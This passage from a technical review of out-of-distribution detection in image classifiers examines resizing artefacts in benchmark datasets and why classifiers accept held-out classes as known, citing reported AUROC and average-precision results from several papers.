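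Nalisnick and colleagues had already reported this behaviour in deep generative models, which learn the distribution of a set of images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports it again in a diffusion model, a more recent kind of generative model. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, and with likelihood as the detection score, its AUROC on SVHN was 9.1%. This means it gave the SVHN house number a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 91% of pairs.

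A different pixel statistic does work on cropped LSUN. Ahmed and Courville got an average precision of about 87.5% just by measuring the strength of the edges in each image. But they chose that statistic after inspecting the patches. Someone who had only the known images would have no particular reason to treat too few edges, rather than too many, as suspicious.

### Cottier's reply

Cottier repeated the experiment with an even simpler model, a single Gaussian for each colour channel. He could reproduce the results on shrunken Tiny ImageNet only when he shrank the images in one particular way.

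That method is nearest-neighbour resampling. To halve the width and height of a picture, it keeps one pixel out of every four. Pixels that were two steps apart become neighbours, so fine detail turns into jagged edges and speckle. Other methods blend nearby pixels and give a smoother result. Cottier thinks the CIFAR-10 images were probably shrunk with one of these, bicubic interpolation. Neighbouring pixels in smooth images tend to have similar values, so a Gaussian model fitted to such images gives jagged ones a very low likelihood, whatever they show.

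He then varied the resampling method and averaged the results over a broad collection of OOD sets, including two kinds of noise. The average precision of the pixel model was:

| Known dataset | Nearest-neighbour | Box | Bicubic | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 63.8% | 53.2% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 40.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.6% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
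| SVHN | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.8% |

For CIFAR-10, changing from nearest-neighbour to bilinear resampling lowers the average across the eight OOD sets by 36.5 points. Only four of those sets (STL-10, LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and Textures) have to be resized to fit CIFAR-10. The other four stay the same, so the average for the resized sets must have fallen by about 73 points.

Bilinear resampling gives lower scores than bicubic, even though bicubic is the more likely match for CIFAR-10. Cottier suspects that heavier smoothing puts the OOD images inside the distribution of the known ones, as with the flat LSUN patches, but he did not test this.

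Cottier concludes that the pixel model is far from solving between-dataset tests for CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet classifiers when the images are resized consistently. He attributes its earlier success to how Liang and colleagues prepared their images, and does not blame Ahmed and Courville, who used the datasets as they found them.

His reply does not refute two results. First, the pixel model also scored 96.84% on cropped Tiny ImageNet. Cropping involves no resampling, so nearest-neighbour artefacts from shrinking can't explain that score. Second, when SVHN is the known dataset, the pixel model is almost perfect under every resampling method. Cottier accepted that this task was nearly solved and dropped SVHN as a training dataset.

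The SVHN and Tiny ImageNet rows probably differ for the same reason that cropped LSUN was hard. SVHN's close-ups of house numbers are much alike, so most other pictures fall outside their distribution, whereas Tiny ImageNet is so varied that many other pictures fall within its distribution.

### Later checks on resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found the same fault in the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets independently of Cottier's thesis. They used a still simpler detector, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

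TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector flags images for which this total is far from the average of the training images, in either direction. Tack and colleagues also made new versions of both sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset for this smoothness score, for MSP from an ordinary classifier, and for a detector based on a network that learns without class labels to predict how far someone has rotated a picture:

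| OOD images | Smoothness | MSP | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original shrinking | 95.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| LSUN, new version | 44.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, original shrinking | 90.5% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, new version | 52.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 79.0% |

Smoothness alone beat MSP on both of the original shrunken sets but fell to about chance or below on the new ones, while MSP lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet. Across all six tests, the smoothness score ranges from 44% to 96%, and MSP from 86% to 91%. The artefact seems to have contributed little to MSP's result, even though it would have been enough to solve the test.

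The rotation detector lost more, 11.5 points on LSUN and 7.3 on ImageNet. Tack and colleagues also drew new images, so these drops don't measure the effect of the resizing artefact alone. The new ImageNet set, for example, comes from 30 ImageNet classes rather than from Tiny ImageNet. But both detectors faced the same change of images, so the rotation detector's larger drops suggest that it depended more on how the images looked.

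Resizing can also reveal which dataset an image comes from, because it blurs some datasets more than others, as Heng and colleagues showed four years later. Their detector measures how fast and how sharply an image changes as a diffusion model gradually turns it into noise. The model they used takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while larger images have to be shrunk and stay sharp.

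With CIFAR-10 as known and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as OOD, this difference produced an AUROC of 99.9%. When Heng and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging both groups in the same way, AUROC fell to 50.2%. Across all 12 pairs of datasets they tested, the average fell from 94.2% to 85.0%. AUROC did not change for pairs whose images start at the same size, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN (85.6%) and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (58.0%).

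The same method scored 89.7% on this pair when the diffusion model had been trained on CelebA, so the score of 50.2% does not mean that faces and CIFAR-10 objects are indistinguishable without the blur. However, the model trained on CelebA had already learned from the OOD dataset.

### How much of the claim survives

Ahmed and Courville called the existing between-dataset tests trivial. They were right about the shrunken sets that Liang and colleagues made, since two very different pixel detectors nearly solved them, and Cottier traced this success to the resizing. High scores on these sets are weak evidence that a detector can recognise unfamiliar objects, but researchers still compare newer methods with results from papers that used them.

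This criticism does not apply to all between-dataset tests. With consistent resizing, neither Cottier's pixel model nor the smoothness score comes close to solving the CIFAR-10 tests as a whole. The clearest exception is CIFAR-100, which shares its image source with CIFAR-10 and on which the smoothness score is close to chance. The problem depends on whether the two groups of images were collected and processed in the same way, which is possible without holding out any classes.

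However, careful resizing removes only one kind of mark. The smoothness score still reaches 86% on SVHN, because close-ups of house numbers really do differ in smoothness from typical CIFAR-10 photographs. There may also be subtler marks, like those Liu and He's networks detected, that the two simple pixel detectors missed.

The existence of an easy shortcut does not prove that a detector used it, as the results for MSP show. A more direct check is to run a pixel model on the same images and see how much better the detector does. Cottier kept his Gaussian model in his benchmark to measure what a neural network contributes beyond simple pixel statistics.

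## Why classifiers mistake held-out classes for known ones

When the known and held-out classes come from the same dataset, most of the differences found between separate image collections are absent, so a detector has to rely mainly on the objects in the images. To tell those objects apart, it depends on the classifier's features, which are trained only to distinguish the known classes from one another.

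### A held-out automobile, step by step

Suppose someone trains a classifier on nine CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out automobiles and keeping trucks, and then gives it a picture of an automobile.

1. During training, the loss falls when truck pictures get a higher truck logit relative to the other eight. Wheels, a windscreen and a stretch of road go a long way towards this, because the other eight classes mostly lack them.
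2. Learning how a truck differs from an automobile brings no extra reward, because the training set has no automobiles to confuse it with.
3. The new picture also shows wheels, a windscreen and a road, so its feature vector lands near those of the trucks.
4. The truck logit comes out high and the others low. The image gets a high detection score and passes as known.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the truck logit is the sum of 4 for visible wheels, 3 for a windscreen and 1 for a tall cargo body, while the other eight logits stay at 0.

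| Picture | Wheels | Windscreen | Cargo body | Truck logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | yes | yes | yes | 8 | 99.7% |
| Held-out automobile | yes | yes | no | 7 | 99.3% |
| Truck with its wheels hidden | no | yes | yes | 4 | 87.2% |

Any threshold that accepts the truck with hidden wheels also accepts the automobile, even if the score is the maximum logit. If automobiles were a known class, the classifier would need to give the cargo body a much larger weight, because it would be the main feature distinguishing trucks from automobiles.

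Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the same effect with real photographs. They trained a classifier to distinguish the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

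### Ten classes, held out in turn

The dog experiment is a single case, and a rather favourable one for the argument. In 2019, Ahmed and Courville had run the test on every CIFAR-10 class. These are their results for MSP, from the hardest held-out class to the easiest:

| Held-out class | Average precision | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Dog | 25.4% | 96.6% |
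| Truck | 27.2% | 96.0% |
| Ship | 28.4% | 95.7% |
| Horse | 36.2% | 95.6% |
| Cat | 38.1% | 97.1% |
| Frog | 40.9% | 95.7% |
| Airplane | 43.3% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 46.6% | 95.9% |
| Deer | 49.1% | 95.9% |
| **Average** | **34.9%** | **96.0%** |

A classifier that is about 96% accurate on its known classes performs close to the 10% chance level when detecting automobiles as a new class. The three held-out classes that are hardest to detect each clearly resemble a known class.

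Deer are the easiest class to detect even though the classifier knows horses, so having a similar known class does not always make a held-out class hard to detect. Perhaps the softmax splits a deer's probability among several classes because deer have legs like horses and green backgrounds like birds and frogs, but Ahmed and Courville did not test this. Difficulty also depends on which class in a similar pair is held out. Trucks are easier to detect for a classifier that knows automobiles than automobiles are for one that knows trucks, and the same goes for cats and dogs. A measure of closeness that is the same in both directions cannot account for this difference.

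Accuracy is highest in the runs that hold out either cats or dogs, because the classifier can no longer confuse the two. The images of the held-out class that used to cause classification errors are now OOD images that it accepts as a known class.

This shift is easier to see in the five narrow datasets that Ahmed and Courville built from ImageNet:

| Dataset | Chance | Average precision of MSP | Gain over chance | Accuracy |
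|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 25.9 points | 88.2% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 15.6 points | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 11.5 points | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 7.5 points | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 4.5 points | 68.4% |

Across the five datasets, detection is better where classification is better, but among the spiders this pattern can reverse. Accuracy on the other five spiders was 77.8% with the garden spider held out, against 60.7% with the tarantula held out, so the garden spider must have caused many of the classifier's mistakes. Yet it was almost undetectable as an OOD class, at 17.4%. Another spider in the set, *Argiope aurantia*, scored 13.0%, which is below chance, because the classifier tended to rate its pictures as more familiar than those of the known spiders. Each of these tests has only 50 OOD images, so the figures for single species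 are rough.

### How close two classes are

Two years before Ahmed and Courville, Liang and colleagues found that ODIN, their modified version of MSP, had trouble detecting held-out classes. They randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 held-out classes, and compared the held-out classes with their usual OOD sets.

To measure how far apart two sets of images V and W are, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

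MMD² = average k(v, v′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 · average k(v, w)

Here k(v, w) = exp(−‖v − w‖² / 2σ²) is a similarity that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. MMD is near zero when images from different sets are about as similar as images from the same set. These are the distances, and the AUROC of a classifier trained on the 80 classes:

| OOD images | MMD | MSP | ODIN |
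|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 held-out classes | 0.057 | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 0.095 | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 0.116 | 76.1% | 90.5% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 0.120 | 77.5% | 91.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 83.4% | 96.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 84.6% | 96.2% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that detection becomes extremely hard when known and OOD images lie "on the same manifold", meaning roughly that both occupy the same thin region in the space of all possible images. The ODIN column fits this conclusion well, but the MSP column does not, because plain MSP detected the held-out classes at least as well as it detected the three shrunken datasets.

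The gap appeared only with ODIN's two changes, which added about 14 points on the shrunken sets and one on the held-out classes. The best temperature for the held-out classes was 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Some of ODIN's advantage on the shrunken sets may come from resizing artefacts rather than from greater differences in the objects, but this experiment can't separate the two.

MMD compares whole sets of images without using their classes, so it can't identify which known class a held-out one resembles. Liang and colleagues plotted a classifier's outputs for an apple, a known class, and a red pepper, a held-out one. The two sets of outputs were very similar, and in both, the second and third largest outputs were close to the largest. Liang and colleagues suggest that the pepper shares features with the known classes, but this is a single pair of images chosen to illustrate the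 point.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a measure that does work class by class, the confusion log probability (CLP). It uses classifiers trained on the known and the OOD classes together, and asks how much probability they give to the known classes when the image comes from an OOD class u:

CLP(u) = log [ average over images x of class u of Σ_k p_k(x) ], summed over the known classes k

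With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, the confusion log probability (CLP) of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes ranges from about −7 to −1. With natural logarithms, those values correspond to average probabilities of 0.1% and 37% that classifiers assign to the known classes. Oranges and oak trees are at the low end. Leopards are at the high end because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs. AUROC tends to fall as CLP rises.

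CLP measures the confusion that remains after a network has trained on both classes. That confusion can be small even for a pair that a classifier would confuse badly if it had trained on only one of them. A classifier has not trained on a held-out class such as automobile, so CLP may make the class look easier to detect than it is.

### Absent features and new features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that a detector based on the maximum logit succeeds mainly because OOD images lack familiar features, and only to a small extent because they contain new ones. An unfamiliar object usually activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so every logit is lower.

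In a classifier trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had an average of about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with about six for images of the four held-out classes.

The missing features could belong to the background. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight of its classes, including dog, bicycle and train, and held out seven, including cat, motorbike and bus. Then they blurred the object in each image of a known class and recorded which features became weaker, since those features must respond at least partly to the object.

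One analysis measured how far the top logit for each of 857 held-out images fell below its average for known images of the predicted class, and which features caused the drop. In the image with the lowest top logit, the drop was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from features that respond to the object's presence and count in favour of the predicted class. Across all the images, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

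The held-out images with the highest scores activated the familiar object features more strongly than an average image of the known class did, and the effect of these features changed sign. The automobile among the trucks would be one such image. Most held-out images activate the features weakly and end up near the centre of the feature space, where a detector can find them, but those that share enough features with a similar known class end up in its cluster. The more a new class resembles a known one, the more confidently the classifier confuses them, a pattern that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

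If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should cause false alarms, as with the truck without visible wheels. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the known objects and leaving the held-out ones sharp, and AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They also predict that a picture of a dog and an unknown object will pass as known, because the dog supplies all the familiar features. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

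Their comparison of the maximum logit with Mahalanobis distance is weaker evidence. They predicted that the maximum logit would do better, because it uses only the features relevant to one class at a time, and it did, by 88.3% to 59.7% on the CIFAR-10 split. But Mahalanobis distance could also do badly for a reason unrelated to familiarity, for instance if hundreds of useless features outweigh a few useful ones.

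The hypothesis also implies that a detector should do better if it looks for what the familiar features leave out. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) follows this up with a method that treats new features as observations the familiar ones can't explain, and finds that counting them reduces missed anomalies.

### Giving the network a reason to learn more

Ahmed and Courville illustrate the problem with an imaginary dataset that contains only one furry animal. A classifier can recognise that animal by its fur texture and ignore its shape. It will do well on its test set but mistake any other furry animal for the one it was trained on. If this explains the errors, detection should improve when the training task requires more than texture, but not when a change only raises accuracy.

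They tried one of each on CIFAR-10. The first change blanked out a 16-by-16 square near the centre of the training images. The other added rotation prediction as a second task, which requires the network to know something about where the parts of an object belong. Classification and rotation prediction share every layer except the last.

| Training | Accuracy | Average precision of MSP |
|---|---|---|
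| Ordinary | 96.0% | 34.9% |
| Centre of the image masked | 96.3% | 34.4% |
| Rotation task added | 96.8% | 40.2% |

Masking did not appear to help detection. Ahmed and Courville say it hurt, but the drop of half a point is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

The rotation task helped some classes much more than others. It raised average precision by 15 points for held-out cats and 11 for frogs, but by only 3 for automobiles and 1 for ships. On the five narrow ImageNet datasets, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points. Predicting how a spider image has been rotated probably requires little of the detail that separates one species from another.

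Winkens and colleagues use a broader task, contrastive training, in which the network receives two altered copies of each image, for example with different cropping and colours. It is trained to place the two copies close together in feature space and far from all other images, including those of the same class. This rewards features that distinguish one truck from another.

Their toy example has points with two coordinates, x1 and x2. The two known classes differ only in x1, and the OOD points can be recognised only by using x2. A network trained just to classify did not need x2 to separate the known classes and reached an AUROC of 67%, while one with contrastive training reached 100%. On real images, contrastive training improved detection of all CIFAR-100 classes, most for those closest to CIFAR-10.

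The most direct remedy is to train on more classes. Dietterich and Guyer picked ten known and ten held-out classes from CIFAR-100. They trained one classifier on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, ignoring the 80 extra logits when computing the second classifier's score. Averaged over five random selections of classes, the AUROC of the maximum logit was 75.7% for the first classifier and 88.6% for the second.

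In the truck example, this means adding buses and tractors to the training set, so that wheels alone no longer identify a truck. The features became more specialised. With ordinary training, most were active on 30% to 50% of the known images, and with the extra classes many more were active only rarely. However, the second classifier also had nine times as many training images. Dietterich and Guyer did not run a control with the same number of images in fewer classes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the variety of classes.

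After this training, held-out images still activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance still reached only 58.8%. The richer features seem to help the classifier recognise known classes more than they help it represent held-out ones.

### What the features lack and what the image cannot settle

A detector might miss an automobile because the picture doesn't contain enough information, or because the network hasn't extracted it. For CIFAR-10, the cause is mostly the network. Liang and colleagues used the same type of network as Ahmed and Courville but trained it on all ten classes, and it misclassified only 3.7% of test images. A network trained to distinguish the classes can therefore nearly always identify them from the pictures.

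Li and colleagues use what they call an oracle to test whether a classifier's features contain the information needed to tell known images from OOD ones. They take features for known and OOD images from a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and test it on new images from the same groups. No real detector could do this, since it would need the OOD images in advance. Where even the oracle fails, the features do not contain the difference, at least not in a form that a linear classifier can use.

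Li and colleagues' hardest test set, ImageNet-OOD, is meant to contain new classes without a change of style. Even with features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, their oracle, a linear classifier, fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

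Ordinary detectors fall well short of the oracle, so they also leave much of the information in the features unused. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, but only a few of them separate the known images from a given OOD set. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but they had to look at the OOD images to choose them. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so no single set of directions chosen beforehand works well for all OOD sets.

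Logit-based scores can also be low when the classifier is unsure between known classes, as with the two dog breeds earlier, so a detector can mistake a known image for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and logit scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Low scores often come from hard images of known classes. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues' classifier was right for up to 98.5% of the known images in the top 80% by score, and for about 82% of the rest.

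A classifier trained with an explicit "unknown" class can still mistake held-out classes for known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to a porcupine than to a cup.

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained only on known classes to detect OOD images is fundamentally flawed. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because a network may learn features that its training doesn't require, or learn enough related ones. In Cottier's tests on random halves of CIFAR-10, MSP still ordered 82.9% of pairs correctly, far more than the experiment with cats and dogs would suggest. More varied training also narrows the gap, as the 80 extra classes did, and Li and colleagues themselves find that large-scale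 pre-training generally helps.

Their alternative is to estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), so estimating it requires some idea of what the OOD images look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Cottier's definition of OOD makes such an assumption by comparing the training distribution with a wide world of pictures, but it is still difficult to decide which pictures belong in that world.

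Some errors would remain even with perfect features, because some images could belong to either a known or a held-out class. A tight crop of a wheel and a headlight may come from a truck or an automobile. Suppose 10% of known images and 60% of OOD images are ambiguous in this way, and nothing distinguishes the known ones from the OOD ones. Both images are then ambiguous in 6% of known–OOD pairs. A detector can order these pairs correctly only half the time, so the best possible AUROC is 97%. Even this large overlap lowers AUROC by only 3 points, much less than detectors usually lose on held-out classes.

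Choosing a threshold is harder because the best choice depends on the share of incoming images that are OOD, which can't be determined from the training images. If half are OOD, accepting the ambiguous images causes errors on 30% of all images and rejecting them causes errors on 5%, so the detector should reject them. If only a tenth are OOD, accepting them causes errors on 6% and rejecting them on 9%, so it should accept them.

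Fang and colleagues raised the general question in 2022, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) takes it further. "Learnable" here means that with enough training images, a learner gets as close as we like to the best detector available to it. If π is the share of OOD images, R_in(h) the error of a detector h on known images and R_out(h) its error on OOD images, then learnability requires that

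min R(h) = (1 − π) · min R_in(h) + π · min R_out(h)

where R(h) is the overall error and each minimum runs over all available detectors. (Strictly, these are infima, values that a detector may approach without reaching.) The learner never sees an OOD image, so it has to produce the same detector whatever π turns out to be. That works only if one detector can do as well on each group as a specialist for that group.

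The condition fails when known and OOD images overlap. The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts every image and classifies the known ones correctly makes no errors on known images, and one that rejects every image makes no errors on OOD images. The left-hand side is above zero, because any single detector has to accept or reject each ambiguous image and gets some of them wrong.

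Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the negative theoretical results highly pessimistic compared with detectors that work reasonably well in practice. They use learning theory's long-standing distinction between uniform guarantees, where one number of training images is enough in every case, and non-uniform guarantees, where the number can depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive when only a non-uniform guarantee is required. More training images still can't separate two identical pictures, but they can help when the groups differ and the learner hasn't seen enough images to find the boundary.

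## How far the score falls when one model takes both tests

If one paper reports an AUROC of 95% on house numbers and another reports 75% on held-out classes, the gap may come from differences in their networks, known classes or detection scores rather than from the choice of test. To measure the effect of the test alone, researchers have to run both tests on the same trained classifier.

### Half of ImageNet and half of Places

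In 2019, Roady and colleagues ran all three tests (noise, the other dataset and held-out classes) on their two classifiers, one trained on half of ImageNet-1k and the other on half of Places, without retraining them between tests. Both classifiers used ResNet-18, which is small by today's standards.

Two of the detectors in the table work differently from the scores described earlier. OpenMax compares an image's activations with those typical of each known class and moves some of the probability to an extra "unknown" class. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a single boundary around the features of all the known images. The figures are AUROC, averaged over five runs:

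| Detector | ImageNet classifier: noise | Places scenes | Held-out ImageNet classes | Places classifier: noise | ImageNet objects | Held-out Places classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 100.0% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| OpenMax | 85.5% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 99.2% | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| One-class SVM | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.6% | 80.4% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
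| Mahalanobis distance | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

For MSP on ImageNet, the score falls 15.3 points when the test images change from noise to real photographs from another dataset, and only 3.8 points more when they change to held-out classes. For ODIN, this second drop is 5.4 points. The noise scores are somewhat inflated because Roady and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on Gaussian noise.

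The Places classifier shows an even smaller gap for MSP, 1.5 points, but MSP was already close to chance between datasets, so its score had little room to fall. The classifier itself labeled only 55% of its known scenes correctly, compared with 78% for the ImageNet classifier. OpenMax did much better than MSP between datasets, but its score fell 17 points on the within-dataset test.

Larger networks did better on both tests. Roady and colleagues varied the ImageNet classifier's depth from 10 to 152 layers and, separately, its width. Detection performance roughly tracked classification accuracy, and networks of different depth but similar accuracy detected OOD images about equally well.

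### Training on a background class

The same experiment included a training method that widened the gap a great deal. The classifier also sees "background" images that belong to none of its known classes. The training loss pushes these images towards equal probabilities for all known classes and towards features close to zero. The AUROC of MSP changed as follows:

| Classifier | Test | Ordinary training | With background images |
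|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Places scenes | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | Held-out classes | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Places | ImageNet objects | 60.4% | 86.0% |
| Places | Held-out classes | 58.9% | 60.0% |

On Places, the gain was almost 26 points in the between-dataset test and about one point in the within-dataset test. This is probably because the background images came from the same dataset as the OOD images in the between-dataset test. Roady and colleagues used background images from ImageNet for the Places classifier and from Places for the ImageNet classifier. The Places classifier had therefore learned to give low scores to ImageNet photographs before it was tested on them. The larger gain is weak evidence of how it would treat a third dataset, and the training hardly helped it detect unfamiliar kinds of scene.

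ODIN is a partial exception. Background training raised its score on the held-out Places classes from 47.4%, which is below chance, to 64.3%. On the held-out ImageNet classes, its score rose by only 0.4 points.

Roady and colleagues also doubt that background training is practical for large classifiers. With 1,000 known classes, it becomes very difficult to find background images that contain none of them.

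### Random halves of smaller datasets

A year later, Cottier ran the comparison on his random halves of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ten classifiers per dataset. The between-dataset figures are averages over six OOD sets for the CIFAR classifiers and seven for the Tiny ImageNet classifiers, including two sets of random noise in each case.

Besides MSP, he tested a classifier also trained to predict rotation. This classifier's detection score combines the class probabilities with the errors it makes on four rotated copies of the image. The pixel model is the simple Gaussian he used to check for resizing artefacts.

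| Known classes from | Detector | AUROC, between | AUROC, within | FPR95, between | FPR95, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.4% | 82.9% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation network | 97.5% | 88.4% | 11.8% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel model | 64.6% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 79.5% | 76.3% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rotation network | 87.9% | 78.6% | 35.9% | 65.4% |
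| CIFAR-100 | Pixel model | 66.3% | 51.0% | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MSP | 67.4% | 72.6% | 64.5% | 66.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Pixel model | 33.2% | 49.4% | 74.0% | 95.0% |

The pixel model scores at chance on held-out classes for all three datasets, so any success the neural detectors have on those classes doesn't come from simple pixel statistics.

The rotation network has the best AUROC on both CIFAR tests, but its score also falls further than MSP's, by 9.1 points against 5.5 on CIFAR-10. Its results on individual OOD sets suggest why. It reached at least 98.5% on noise, textures and house numbers, 95.1% on LSUN scenes and 93.3% on CIFAR-100. Noise and many textures have no right way up, so the network makes large errors when predicting their rotation. But a horse stands on its legs like a deer, so a network trained on deer can probably tell which way up a horse is, even if horses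 were held out of training.

The false-positive rates look much worse than the AUROC figures. Cottier treats OOD images as the positives, so his FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged, not the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. For the rotation network on CIFAR-10, catching 95% of OOD images means rejecting about 12% of known images in the between-dataset tests and more than half in the within-dataset test.

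A small example shows how AUROC can stay high while this rate gets so bad. Suppose 90% of the OOD images score below every known image, and the other 10% are lookalikes whose scores follow the same distribution as those of the known images. AUROC is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the detector has to catch half of the lookalikes, which means also flagging half of the known images, so Cottier's FPR95 is 50%. Under the more common definition, the detector accepts 95% of the known images and therefore 95% of the lookalikes, or 9.5% of all OOD images, so FPR95 is 9.5%.

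Cottier's rate thus depends heavily on the OOD images that look most familiar, and held-out classes contain many of them. For a user who must catch nearly every unfamiliar object, the within-dataset result is worse than one would expect from a nine-point fall in AUROC.

The results also varied widely between splits. Across the ten random halves of CIFAR-10, within-dataset AUROC ranged from 74.2% to 87.5% for MSP and from 75.7% to 96.7% for the rotation network. On its easiest split, MSP scored almost as high as its between-dataset average, so a single split could have shown a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 14 points. Some of this variation may come from differences between training runs, because Cottier trained only one classifier per split.

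CIFAR-100 images come from the same source as CIFAR-10 images. With the CIFAR-10 classifiers, MSP scored 86.1% on CIFAR-100, about midway between its scores on LSUN scenes (90.2%) and the held-out classes (82.9%). The CIFAR-100 classifiers scored 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on their own held-out classes. Most of the gap disappears when the source of the images is nearly the same, but this may also be because the objects in CIFAR-100 resemble the known classes more than scenes do.

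### A comparison that changes the classifier as well

Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022), in *SHELS*, ran both kinds of test on five datasets. Their method trains each class to use its own combination of high-level features, so that a new class should produce a combination that matches none of them. They compared it with an earlier detector based on the angle between an image's features and the weights of each class. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. The figures are AUROC over ten trials:

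| Known dataset | OOD datasets | SHELS, between | SHELS, within | Earlier detector, between | Earlier detector, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 88% | 79% | 77% | 74% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10; SVHN | 96%; 98% | 88% | 90%; 94% | 81% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10; GTSRB | 90%; 88% | 82% | 90%; 89% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB; SVHN | 93%; 97% | 70% | 92%; 95% | 69% |

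Every model scores lower on the within-dataset test than on the between-dataset test. The drop is 3 to 13 points on the first four datasets and 23 to 27 points on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 row is the least reliable of the five. Gummadi and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet for the between-dataset test and a smaller network without pretraining for the within-dataset test. When Cottier kept the classifier fixed, the score on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.5 and 9.1 points. The detectors also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the drop in this row may come from the change of network.

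The other rows have a milder version of the same problem. The classifiers in the between-dataset test were trained on every class, while those in the within-dataset test were trained on about half. Having fewer classes makes classification easier, but it also does less to push the network toward learning varied features. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 training classes, detection of held-out classes improved by 13 points. Some of the difference in the table could therefore come from what the classifiers learned rather than from the images they had to reject.

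### When held-out classes are the easier test

Roady and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance detected held-out classes better than images from the other dataset, for all three training methods and both training datasets. For the ordinary ImageNet classifier, its AUROC was 68.9% on held-out classes and 59.2% on Places. With background training on ImageNet, the AUROC on Places fell to 40.3%, so a scene usually scored as more familiar than a known object.

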